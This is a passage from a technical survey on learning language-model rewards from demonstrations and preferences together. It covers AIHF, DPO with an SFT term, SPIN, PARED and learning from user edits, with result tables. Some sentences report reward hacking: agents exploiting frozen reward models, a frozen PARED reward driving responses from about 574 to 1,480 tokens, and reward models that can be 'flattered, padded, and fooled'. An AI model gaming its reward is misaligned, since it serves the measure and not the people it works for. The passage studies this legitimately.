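Here π_R is the best policy for R, again with a KL penalty towards some starting policy π₀. Requiring the policy to be the best one for R makes the demonstrations inform the reward. Otherwise, training could make the demonstrations more probable by changing the policy without changing the reward.

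The weight w reflects the relative size of the two datasets. If w equals the number of demonstrations divided by the number of preferences, each demonstration and each preference counts once, as in Bayes' rule. If w is zero, the problem splits into the two steps of ordinary RLHF.

The probability of a demonstration under π_R has the familiar difficult denominator, a sum over every possible response. Its gradient, however, has a simple form:

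gradient of log π_R(demonstration) = (1/λ) × [gradient of R(demonstration) − average gradient of R over responses from π_R]

The program can estimate the average by sampling responses from the model, so it never has to compute the sum. AIHF then alternates between improving the policy and improving the reward:

1. With the reward fixed, reinforcement learning improves the language model.
2. The program draws a demonstration, a response from the current model and a preference pair.
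3. It adjusts the reward model to raise the reward of the demonstration and lower that of the model's own response. It also raises the reward of the preferred response in the pair and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger push when the current reward disagrees with the person's choice.
4. It returns to step 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and 75 percent of the demonstrations give A. If the current model gives A 60 percent of the time, the demonstrations raise A's reward in proportion to the difference of 15 percentage points and lower B's reward by the same amount. They stop changing the rewards when the model also gives A 75 percent of the time.

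Strictly, step 3 needs samples from the best policy for the current reward, but finding that policy every time would take too long, so AIHF samples from the partly trained model instead. Li and colleagues prove that the procedure still approaches a point where the gradient is zero if the reward model is smooth and some other technical assumptions hold, though this point may not be the best solution.

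Two details affect how much the demonstrations count. First, the algorithm in the main text leaves out the factor 1/λ that appears in the appendix's proof. A designer can compensate by adjusting w, but changing λ alone will also change the balance between the sources. Second, Zeng and colleagues note in a later version that the plain difference between two rewards can grow without limit, so they suggest applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference instead of using it directly. Each demonstration then becomes a comparison that nobody made, much like the automatic labels in the Atari experiments, and training no longer follows the demonstrations' exact likelihood.

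The joint approach also requires more computation. Li and colleagues could not run the standard version of step 1 on their hardware for a model with 7 billion parameters. Instead, they had the model generate several responses to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the model on that pair with DPO.

### The two approaches on a small example

The next table assumes one prompt, two possible responses and λ = 1. The staged pipeline multiplies the odds from the two datasets. The joint method starts from a policy that gives both responses equal probability, so under a single reward, writing A rather than B has the same probability as preferring A to B. The joint fit therefore pools the counts. The first row is an example from Li and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

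| Demonstrations of A and B | Preferences for A and B | Probability of A, staged | Probability of A, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 6 and 4 | 0.60 | 56/110 = 0.51 |
| 75 and 25 | 75 and 25 | 0.90 | 150/200 = 0.75 |
| 75 and 25 | 5 and 15 | 0.50 | 80/120 = 0.67 |

In the first row, the two responses are equally good, and the 6-to-4 majority is due to chance. The staged pipeline treats the majority as a real difference, while the joint method combines it with 100 demonstrations that show no difference. Chance typically shifts a share based on 10 choices by about 0.16, but one based on 110 choices by only about 0.05. Swapping the datasets, so that the small one contains the demonstrations, gives the same two results.

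In the third row, the demonstrations favour A by 3 to 1 and the preferences favour B by 3 to 1. The staged pipeline rates A and B equally, although there are five times as many demonstrations as preferences. Pooling gives the larger dataset more influence, which is sensible only if a demonstration and a preference are equally reliable evidence about the same reward.

The penalty's weight, λ, has no effect on the staged figures here because Li and colleagues divide the rewards by λ when they fit the preferences. In the standard pipeline that Zeng and colleagues describe, λ enters only in the reinforcement learning stage, so the odds from the preferences are raised to the power 1/λ, and a weaker penalty would make the figures more extreme. With λ at 0.1, the accidental 6-to-4 majority would become odds of 58 to 1, and the model would give A 98 percent of the time.

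Multiplication also keeps a response at zero probability if the SFT model gives it zero, however much people prefer it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with 50 responses whose true rewards are almost equal. The simulated demonstrations covered only the first 45, while the preferences covered all 50. The staged policy never produced the last five, but the joint policy did.

That test favoured the joint method because it included 2,000 demonstrations and 245,000 comparisons, 200 for each of the 1,225 pairs. With fewer comparisons, the joint method would have treated the absence of the last five responses from the demonstrations as evidence that they were bad. A real SFT model also gives almost every response some probability, so the problem is usually very small probabilities rather than zeros.

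### Double counting or useful sharpening?

The second row of the table shows a different problem, which more data would not solve. If both datasets reflect the same reward, A's reward is higher than B's by log 3, or about 1.1. The joint method recovers that difference. The staged pipeline acts as if it were 2.2, twice the true difference in reward, because it counts the same majority once in the starting model and again in the reward.

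The sharpening may still produce a better model if disagreement in the data is error rather than a real difference in taste. If A is the better response and the people who chose B made a mistake, the ideal model would always give A, and 0.90 is closer to that than 0.75. But if a quarter of people really do want B, the staged model will give B less than a quarter of the time.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a language model should match how often people choose each option. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. In the studies they cite, trained labellers disagreed on 23 and 37 percent of comparisons, so the data are consistent with either explanation.

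Xiao and colleagues' first remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied responses. The best policy is then proportional to exp(R_P), which would give A with probability 0.75 in the second row. This failed on real text. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text poorly, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. They suggest that the reward model may not score meaningless text properly, and almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless. The version that worked keeps the usual penalty for responses to which the SFT model gives low probability.

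The SFT model thus provides information about which responses are sensible text at all and about which sensible responses are more common. Removing the first kind of information is disastrous, but only the second is double counted.

A developer who wants sharper choices can also get them from a jointly learned reward. In the second row, halving λ when training the final policy would raise the probability of A from 0.75 to 0.90. The developer sets this sharpening deliberately, and it applies to every prompt. In the staged pipeline, sharpening depends on how far the two datasets agree, not on their size. Four demonstrations and four preferences, each split 3 to 1, give the same 0.90 as thousands of each with the same split. If the people writing demonstrations and those comparing responses share a bias, such as favoring long answers, the staged pipeline will amplify that too.

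AIHF still does some double counting when its penalty pulls the policy towards an SFT model. Li and colleagues started their language-model training from SFT models. In the second row, a starting policy of 75/25 already matches the demonstrations, so no further difference in reward is needed to fit them, while fitting the preferences still takes a difference of 1.1. With equal amounts of data, the best compromise is a difference of 0.63, and the model gives A with probability 0.85. The paper also derives a preference likelihood that accounts for the starting policy, which would bring the probability back to 0.75, but the algorithm uses the plain Bradley-Terry likelihood.

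In real models, the two rewards in the sum can also differ greatly in size. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses and found that the starting model's preference between them was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of one half, a response that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less probable, and a reward model's 3-to-1 preference for it could not make up the difference. However, comparing two individual responses exaggerates the effect. There are far more possible long responses than short ones, so a model can often write long answers even though each one is improbable.

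### Single-stage losses

Some methods train the language model's probabilities directly on demonstrations and preferences in one run, without a separate reward model. They drop AIHF's requirement that the policy be optimal for an explicit reward.

The simplest adds an SFT term to DPO:

loss = DPO loss on the preferences − w · log π(demonstration)

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives this loss from a worst-case argument. The goal is a policy that does well even under the reward function that makes it look worst compared with a baseline, among reward functions that fit the preferences reasonably well. Applying DPO's substitution to this problem produces the SFT term. Relaxing AIHF leads to the same loss (Zeng and colleagues; Li and colleagues).

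An example from Zeng and colleagues helps explain why the extra term is useful. The starting model gives responses A and B equal probability and never gives C. The only preference is for A over B. DPO can reach its lowest possible loss by never giving B, even if it moves most of the probability of both A and B to C, which the preference data doesn't cover. RLHF cannot move probability to C, because the starting model gives C zero probability. If A is also in the demonstrations, the SFT term removes the problem by penalising any drop in A's probability.

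With only the two responses in the earlier table, DPO with an SFT term gives the same result as AIHF. They differ in larger problems, where AIHF trains on new responses from the model and this single-stage loss uses only stored ones. The single-stage loss therefore takes less compute.

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) also performs SFT and preference training in one run, but without a reference model. It therefore has no fixed SFT policy to multiply the preferences by, and no KL penalty towards one.

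SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, uses only demonstrations. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from an SFT model and repeat a cycle that *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes as follows:

1. The current model responds to every prompt in the demonstration data.
2. Each demonstration becomes the preferred response, and the model's own response becomes the rejected one.
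3. The model trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, using a frozen copy of itself as the reference.
4. The newly trained model replaces the frozen copy.

Chen and colleagues report that the first round of SPIN performed about as well as DPO trained on 62,000 new preference examples. Like LEOPARD, SPIN assumes that every demonstration is better than the model's own attempts. Li and colleagues also tested a version that adds real preferences to the self-play loss, so demonstrations and preferences are both used as comparisons.

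### What developers do in 2025 and 2026

Recent training pipelines still begin with demonstrations, but human preferences now supply only part of the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes SFT, followed by preference training with RLHF or DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It concentrates on the last stage and warns that the reward models used in preference training "can be flattered, padded, and fooled".

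An automatic check can be very simple. Zeng and colleagues describe the scoring rules used in one reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. A response earns 1 point for the right format and loses 1 for the wrong one. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1.5, and a missing or unreadable answer loses 2.

Rule-based rewards cover only what the rules measure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only on such rewards, mixed languages in its responses. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers therefore used SFT and preference-based training in the final stages to improve its language. This partly reversed the usual order, with demonstrations and preferences used to correct problems that the automatic checks had missed.

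For its V4 models of 2026, DeepSeek instead trains separate specialists for different domains, each with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It then combines them through on-policy distillation, in which a single model generates responses and learns to match the probabilities the specialists assign to them. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes, lists mathematics, code and agent tasks among the specialists' domains.

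For tasks that a program cannot easily check, DeepSeek uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment of a response. According to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, this model replaces reward models that output only a number and reduces the need for human annotation.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes how to train such a grader. Several leading models score each sample response against a rubric, a list of criteria, and the median score for each criterion becomes the target. Training then rewards the grader for using the correct format and matching the target scores. These checks are automatic, but for criteria that call for judgement, the target scores are the opinions of other AI models.

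*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a model report from October, describes large-scale reinforcement learning on long agent tasks. The developers increased the variety of tasks and used more computing power for AI grading of groups of attempts. They also added safeguards against reward hacking and released some of their task environments and automatic checkers.

The sum of rewards extends to these longer sequences in principle. If every stage had a KL penalty towards the model from the previous stage and reached its optimum, the final policy would be:

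π(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) · exp(R_preferences(y)/λ₁) · exp(R_checks(y)/λ₂)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and λ₂ is 0.1, the last factor would multiply the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 22,000. This sharpening is easy to defend, because a correct answer to a math problem is correct even if most people would get it wrong.

Treating demonstrations and preferences as independent evidence is harder to defend when AI models supply both. Zeng and colleagues list two widely used public datasets, UltraChat for demonstrations and UltraFeedback for preferences. ChatGPT generated the dialogues in UltraChat, and GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback. Where the two datasets agree, they may reflect tendencies that OpenAI's models share, and a staged pipeline would count those tendencies twice.

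## Do language models improve when the reward is learned from both sources together?

Language models do improve in most published tests, but it is rarely clear that combining the sources is the reason. Joint methods often differ from their baselines in other ways, such as whether the reward keeps changing during training. The models tested are also small by 2026 standards, with at most 8 billion parameters.

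The main evidence comes from AIHF, which fits one reward to both datasets and keeps updating it as the language model improves.

### AIHF on small language models

Li and colleagues first used Pythia, a family of small open models, and a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons between two responses. They treated the preferred responses from 10,000 comparisons as demonstrations and used another 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons as preferences. The language model had 1 billion parameters, and a separate reward model with 7 billion parameters scored its responses.

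| Method | Data used after SFT | Score with 5,000 preferences | Score with 10,000 preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preferences | 0.463 ± 0.093 | 0.474 ± 0.052 |
| IPO, a variant of DPO | Preferences | 0.616 ± 0.076 | 0.650 ± 0.017 |
| SPIN | Demonstrations | 0.625 ± 0.048 | 0.625 ± 0.048 |
| Staged RLHF | Preferences | 0.710 ± 0.085 | 0.896 ± 0.095 |
| Self-play loss plus preferences | Both | 0.640 ± 0.102 | 0.674 ± 0.096 |
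| DPO with an SFT term | Both | 0.752 ± 0.036 | 0.798 ± 0.026 |
| AIHF | Both | 1.167 ± 0.157 | 1.190 ± 0.069 |

AIHF scored higher with 5,000 preferences than staged RLHF with 10,000. Doubling the number of preferences raised the RLHF score by 0.186 but the AIHF score by only 0.023, as we would expect if the demonstrations already contained much of the same information. This fits Li and colleagues' claim that AIHF's advantage is greatest when one dataset is much smaller than the other. AIHF also beat RLHF with models of 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

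However, the two simpler joint methods gained little or nothing over staged RLHF when trained on the same data. DPO with an SFT term scored slightly above staged RLHF with 5,000 preferences and below it with 10,000. Putting both sources into one loss was therefore not enough to produce AIHF's result.

AIHF may do better than staged RLHF because it keeps training its reward model on the language model's latest responses, whereas staged RLHF freezes the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. In the Atari experiments, agents exploited frozen reward models. The published results do not include a control that trains a reward model once on both datasets and then freezes it. If such a model did as well as AIHF, the gain would be due to combining the sources.

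Another problem is that the demonstrations were responses from language models, not examples written by experts. Each was the preferred response in a comparison, and the researchers left out the rejected one. A developer with this dataset could have kept those pairs and used 15,000 or 20,000 comparisons for RLHF. RLHF was still improving with more preferences, so this might have closed part of the gap. The test therefore shows that AIHF makes good use of preferred responses without the rejected ones, but it doesn't show what expert demonstrations would add.

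The scores also come from a reward model, which may overvalue some kinds of response. But AIHF did not train on that reward model, and the model it trained stayed closer to its starting point than the RLHF model did, so AIHF probably did not score higher just by producing strange text.

### Tests with a known reward

Li and colleagues also ran tests in which they knew the true reward. In three simulated robot tasks, a program supplied 10,000 demonstrations from a well-trained agent and 20,000 preferences from earlier, weaker versions of that agent. The table shows the average true reward of each kind of data.

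| Task | Rejected behaviour | Preferred behaviour | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,345 | 3,025 | 3,560 |
| Half Cheetah | 7,226 | 9,434 | 11,635 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 5,092 | 5,453 |

AIHF outperformed staged RLHF, even though AIHF started from a random policy and RLHF started from a policy that imitated the demonstrations. The RLHF stage did not improve on that imitation policy. AIHF also outperformed inverse preference learning, a relative of DPO for tasks with many steps.

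This design favours AIHF. The preferences compare only mediocre behaviour with worse behaviour, so a reward learned from them alone has to be extrapolated to the best behaviour. AIHF also trains its reward model on the demonstrations, which include examples of that behaviour.

The experiments also had no baseline that learned a reward from the demonstrations alone. In Brown and colleagues' tests of LEOPARD, good demonstrations alone did about as well as a mixture of demonstrations and preferences, so the preferences may have added little here too.

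In a test with the same structure, a language model had to complete film reviews with positive sentiment, and an existing sentiment classifier provided the true reward. The researchers trained a model on that reward and collected its responses at different stages of training. They used the highest-scoring responses as demonstrations and built the preferences from the others. With 3,000 demonstrations and 1,000 to 3,000 preferences, AIHF earned more reward than the baselines at almost every distance from the starting model.

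The researchers also compared the learned rewards with the true reward, using 1,000 examples of each kind of feedback. The scores that AIHF's reward model gave to new reviews had nearly the same distribution as the true scores, while those from the RLHF reward model did not. This suggests that the reward itself had improved, although the demonstrations were again better than anything in the preference data.

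### AIHF on a model with 7 billion parameters

The larger test started from a version of Mistral 7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat, and used about 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations and 61,000 UltraFeedback preferences. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on six benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and the other five cover general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

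| Method | Average of six benchmarks | TruthfulQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.46% | 42.96% | 62.76% |
| SPIN | 60.35% | 43.66% | 63.69% |
| IPO | 62.08% | 48.29% | 64.83% |
| DPO | 63.19% | 53.17% | 65.19% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 64.29% | 60.03% | 65.14% |
| Self-play loss plus preferences | 64.50% | 58.29% | 65.74% |
| AIHF | 64.75% | 58.38% | 66.02% |

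AIHF beat DPO by 1.56 percentage points on average, and more than half of that came from TruthfulQA. All of the gain from adding an SFT term to DPO came from TruthfulQA. These benchmarks mostly have right and wrong answers, so they provide little evidence of whether people would prefer the model's responses.

The methods had access to broadly the same data, since AIHF reused the UltraChat demonstrations that the DPO model had already learned from during SFT. But AIHF trained on new responses from the model, while the DPO baseline used only stored pairs and therefore less computing power.

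A fairer baseline would be a language model trained by AIHF's procedure, but with a reward model trained only on preferences. Li and colleagues trained such a reward model for a separate test, but they report no language model trained with it. The model they call RLHF in this comparison is Zephyr-7B-beta, a public model whose developers used DPO. It averaged 61.68 percent.

They also varied the weight of the SFT term, which controls how much the demonstrations influence the simpler joint method. The average rose as the weight fell, from 63.46 percent at 0.01 to 63.80 percent at 0.001 and 64.28 percent at 0.0001.

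That influence was very small. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes up the log-probability of a preferred response with a strength of λ/2. At the common setting of λ = 0.1, this strength is 0.05, which is 500 times the smallest SFT weight. A method so close to DPO should give nearly the same result, yet it scored 1.1 points higher. Perhaps a tiny SFT term is enough to stabilise training, but the difference could also come from other settings or from chance. The paper reports no repeated runs at this size.

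### Did the reward model improve?

RewardBench is a more direct test. Given pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, it measures how often a reward model gives that one the higher score, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues compared a reward model trained on UltraFeedback preferences with one trained on both those preferences and UltraChat demonstrations. As Zeng and colleagues describe the test, the joint reward model treats each demonstration as better than the starting model's own response to the same prompt. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) covered the case missing from this comparison by starting from the same Mistral model and learning a reward from UltraChat alone.

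| Reward learned from | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 79.61% | 62.72% | 48.92% | 87.88% | 69.78% |
| Preferences | 95.11% | 56.58% | 63.69% | 69.22% | 71.15% |
| Both | 94.41% | 55.37% | 63.98% | 76.75% | 72.63% |

Adding demonstrations to preferences raised the average score by about 1.5 points. Reasoning improved by 7.5 points, safety barely changed, and both chat categories got slightly worse. The gain in reasoning is what we would expect, because the reward learned from demonstrations alone was strongest there.

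The preferences, in turn, made up for the demonstrations' serious weakness on safety. Before learning from demonstrations, the starting model gave the safer response a higher probability 62 percent of the time. After two rounds of learning from demonstrations alone, the reward model was no better than guessing at which response was safer. UltraChat may contain too few refusals of harmful requests to teach a model when refusing is right.

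This is the best evidence in the AIHF work that the two sources complement each other in a language model's reward, but it is limited. The first row comes from a different training procedure, and the joint reward model had many more training pairs than the one trained only on preferences. Some of the 1.5 points may therefore come from the amount of data rather than the mixture. MAVRL similarly lost its advantage on the grids once every condition had the same total amount of feedback. Most of these demonstrations and preference labels also came from OpenAI's models, so the test provides little evidence about combining human sources.

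In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues were still presenting these Mistral results as the evidence for AIHF, without tests on newer or larger models.

### Rewards from demonstrations alone

If a reward learned only from demonstrations already improves on SFT, some of a joint method's gain may not require preferences. Researchers had begun to test this by 2024, when *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes this approach as a natural fit for tasks whose results a program can't check.

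Zeng, Liu and colleagues alternate between improving the reward and the language model, as in AIHF, but using demonstrations and no preferences. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, two rounds raised the average on the six benchmarks from 60.03 to 62.76 percent. These averages are not comparable with AIHF's, because the two papers scored one benchmark differently. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that another AI model grades from 1 to 10, the score rose from 5.37 to 6.60. SPIN, which used the same demonstrations without a separate reward model, reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second.

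They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. An AI judge preferred its summaries to those of a 6.9-billion-parameter model 24 percent of the time after SFT, and 33 percent after learning the reward. But the larger model, which its developers had trained with RLHF on human preferences, had written the 10,000 demonstrations. The smaller model therefore learned from human preferences indirectly, even though its training data contained no comparisons.

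*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) tested a much simpler reward called PARED. Its eight named features cover the length of the response, its mix of topics, and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another AI model. A classifier learns which combinations of features distinguish demonstrations from the language model's own responses. The more a response resembles a demonstration, the higher its reward.

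GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, with separate answers for adults and children. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and an AI judge compared its answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50 percent means no improvement.

| Training | Win rate, 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate, 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 64.6% |
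| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | not reported |
| SFT, then the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward | 73.8% | not reported |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, the learned reward worked best after SFT and could not replace it. DPO learned from the same demonstrations, each paired with one of the model's own responses as the rejected option, so PARED's 3.8-point lead over DPO doesn't come from extra demonstrations. The lead is small, though, and the two methods' 95 percent intervals overlap.

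But the reward does not depend on demonstrations alone, because two of its features are another model's ratings of quality. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3, an open model with 4 billion parameters, SFT followed by direct use of those ratings gave a win rate of 75.9 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for PARED. SFT alone brought no improvement in that experiment.

PARED also provides evidence about the confound in the AIHF tests. In the main experiment, the classifier keeps learning from the language model's latest responses. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the classifier, the win rate after SFT was 58.1 percent, compared with 85.8 percent with updates. The frozen reward favoured longer responses, and the average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. With updates, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

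Both runs used the same demonstrations and starting model, so updating the reward accounts for the difference of nearly 28 points. When the researchers removed length from the features, updating made almost no difference (84.6 percent against 83.7). In this experiment, updating helped mainly by stopping the model from exploiting one flaw. The same effect may explain part of AIHF's lead over staged RLHF.

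A classifier of this kind can also learn to tell who wrote a response instead of how good it is. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) tries to avoid this by replacing the demonstrations with responses from the SFT model, so that both sets of responses come from versions of the same model. Neither AIHF nor *From Demonstrations to Rewards* does this.

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, learn a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single value. After each token, their network outputs the mean and standard deviation of the reward. Training on demonstrations has three parts:

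- It makes the demonstrated tokens more probable, as SFT does.
- It keeps the reward distribution close to an initial belief.
- It makes the change in estimated long-term reward from one token to the next consistent with the reward distribution.

A second version of Cai and colleagues' method learns from preferences by treating preferred responses as examples to follow and rejected ones as examples to avoid. They report that it gives better results than Bradley-Terry reward models and DPO. They apply the method to either demonstrations or preferences, so the comparison tests a different way of learning a reward and doesn't show whether combining the two sources helps.

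*Right in the Right Way* (Wiliński and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations with automatic checks instead of preferences. It adds a reward learned from demonstrations to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The aim is to keep the qualities of the demonstrations and make the checks harder to exploit.

### Learning from users' edits

When someone edits a language model's draft, the edited text is a demonstration. It is also presumably better than the draft, so the edit supplies a preference, much like a correction to a robot's movement. The number of changes indicates how bad the draft was.

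Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared four ways of learning from users' edits to a model's drafts. SFT imitates the edited text. DPO treats the edited text as preferred to the draft. A joint method adds the two losses, as Li and colleagues did. The fourth method trains one model with each of the first three methods, then tries them out on the user and increasingly picks the model whose drafts need the fewest edits.

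Their theory predicts when each source should work. SFT can only make a model as good as the edited text. If a user turns any draft into the ideal response at least 30 percent of the time, a model that copies the edits perfectly closes at least 30 percent of the gap between the starting model and the ideal one. Up to 70 percent of the gap may remain, however many edits the model sees.

DPO does not have this limit, because it can learn from an edit that improves a response without making it ideal. The stored responses do need to cover the kinds of text that matter. DPO also assumes that if the ideal model would write B three times as often as A, users edit A into B three times as often as they edit B into A. Under this assumption, edits follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the expected amount of editing as a negative reward.

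The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, and another language model simulated users with hidden preferences about style. "Thorough" users edited each draft to fit all of their preferences, while "partial" users addressed only some of them. There were 20,000 edited examples for summaries and 10,000 for emails. The table shows how much a thorough user then had to edit the trained model's text, as a share of its length, so lower numbers are better.

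| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training with the joint loss produced much better summaries than training on either source alone. For emails, the joint loss matched DPO only when the edits were thorough. With partial edits, it did clearly worse than DPO and barely better than no training. It still did worse than DPO when a different language model played the user at test time (0.40 for the joint loss and 0.30 for DPO, where lower is better).

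Misra and colleagues suggest that a poorly chosen weight on the SFT term may explain the failure. They picked the weight that best predicted held-out edits, which is not necessarily the weight that minimises editing. Another possible reason, based on their theory, is that the SFT term trains the model to imitate partial edits, which are poor examples. Choosing between the trained models avoided the worst failures but was not the best option in any of the four settings.

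All the methods learned from the same edits, so the joint loss's advantage on summaries did not come from having more data. But DPO was a weak baseline there. On thorough edits it did worse than no training, and the researchers had to cut off repeated text in its output. The SFT term may have helped mainly by keeping DPO stable, rather than by adding information about what users wanted.

The study also has no baseline that runs SFT on the edits and then DPO, so it cannot show whether learning from both sources at once is better than learning from one and then the other. The researchers did not test the third source, a reward learned from the number of changes, because it was too difficult to implement.

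A second source may also add less than its richer format suggests. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analyses a public dataset of preferences, scores and written comments. Simple preferences captured most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall verdict, and scores and comments added little. But that verdict was itself a preference, so the comparison favoured preferences, and the analysis did not cover demonstrations. The survey concludes that richer feedback matters more for specific goals, such as finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning.

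## Can the robot methods for choosing and weighting feedback be used on language models?

Some of the ideas carry over to language models, but the formulas rarely do. DemPref, INQUIRE and similar methods assume a learner that can track its uncertainty about a few reward weights, ask one question at a time, and learn from a single person whose reliability is known. Most of these assumptions fail in language model training, so researchers have tried substitutes. In some tests, careful selection cut the number of comparisons by a third or more, but in others it did no better than choosing at random.

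| Robot methods assume | In language model training | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A belief over a few reward weights | The reward model can have billions of parameters | An ensemble of reward models |
| The learner designs a question, hears the answer and updates | New responses are easy to generate, but people label them in large batches | Scoring many possible pairs and picking a varied batch |
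| One teacher with one reward | Many annotators, who often disagree | An average reward, or a separate model for each user |
| A known β for each source | Reliability varies with the annotator and the task | Test questions with trusted answers |
| Demonstrations cost more than comparisons | Published prices for the two are similar | A fixed split of the budget |

### Measuring uncertainty in a large reward model

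Sampling weight vectors, as DemPref does, is impractical for a network with billions of parameters. The usual replacement is an ensemble of reward models, like the three networks that Mehta and Losey trained for robot arms.

Gleave and Irving tried this on summaries of Reddit posts in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They copied a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new final layer, and fine-tuned each on a different random half of the data. The learner could choose 4,096 human comparisons from a pool of about 93,000. For each choice, it scored 16 random comparisons and took the highest-scoring one.

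None of the three scores tested did significantly better than random selection. One gave priority to pairs where the predicted answer was closest to 50/50. It has the same flaw as volume removal, since it may pick pairs of summaries that people find equally good. Another gave priority to pairs on which the ensemble disagreed. Like information gain, it should avoid that flaw, but only if the disagreement reflects what the models have yet to learn.

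To check this, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles of reward models on part of the data and compared the disagreement within each ensemble with its errors. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 is perfect. They suspect that the models in each ensemble were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained network. An earlier ensemble method had helped on about three quarters of a set of simulated robot tasks and Atari games, where reward models are usually trained from scratch.

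Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, had more success with the same human comparisons. They left a 7-billion-parameter language model unchanged and trained an ensemble of small networks on its internal features. They scored prompts by estimated information gain, plus a bonus for being unlike those already chosen.

The resulting reward model predicted people's choices as well as one trained on randomly selected data, but needed 33 percent fewer comparisons. In tests on summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts, the reduction was 68 percent. On the Reddit posts, the reduction stayed at 31 to 33 percent with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

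Without the bonus, information gain helped somewhat on the news articles but did no better than random selection on the Reddit posts. The problem is that with many annotators working in parallel, the learner has to choose a whole batch of questions before it receives any answers, and the highest-scoring questions may be nearly identical.

In an earlier example, a question with a clear choice under both candidate rewards had an information gain of 0.71 bits. Asking it again would add only 0.17 bits, even if the errors in the two answers were independent. But a learner that scores each question separately gives both copies a score of 0.71 bits. In Melo and colleagues' experiment, only about 70 percent of the prompts in each batch were distinct when the learner used information gain alone.

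The saving may be smaller on datasets with fewer repeated prompts. This pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so each appeared between six and seven times on average, and random selection kept drawing repeats. Melo and colleagues did not train a language model on the learned reward, so the result concerns only the reward model's predictions.

### Which responses should people compare?

Designing questions is easier with language models than with robots in one respect, because a model can write new responses to any prompt in seconds. Deciding which two responses to compare is harder than generating them.

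Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, developed a selection rule for DPO:

1. The language model writes two responses to each of several thousand prompts.
2. A program calculates the difference in reward that the model's own probabilities imply for each pair.
3. The 128 pairs with the largest differences go to an annotator, in this case GPT-4.
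4. The model returns to its original weights and trains on all the labels collected so far.

This method selects the pairs on which the model is most confident. That is almost the reverse of the robot rule, which uses information gain to avoid questions whose answers the learner can predict. Muldrew and colleagues argue that many of the model's confident predictions are wrong early in training, and that a model trained with DPO learns most from confident mistakes.

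They tested it on models with about 800 million parameters. In writing positive completions of film reviews, the trained model beat the original 82 percent of the time after 256 labels, compared with 76 percent for random selection. After 768 labels, the figures were 90 and 88 percent. In summarizing Reddit posts, the trained model beat human-written summaries 60 percent of the time after 512 labels, compared with 56 percent for random selection. GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and judged these results.

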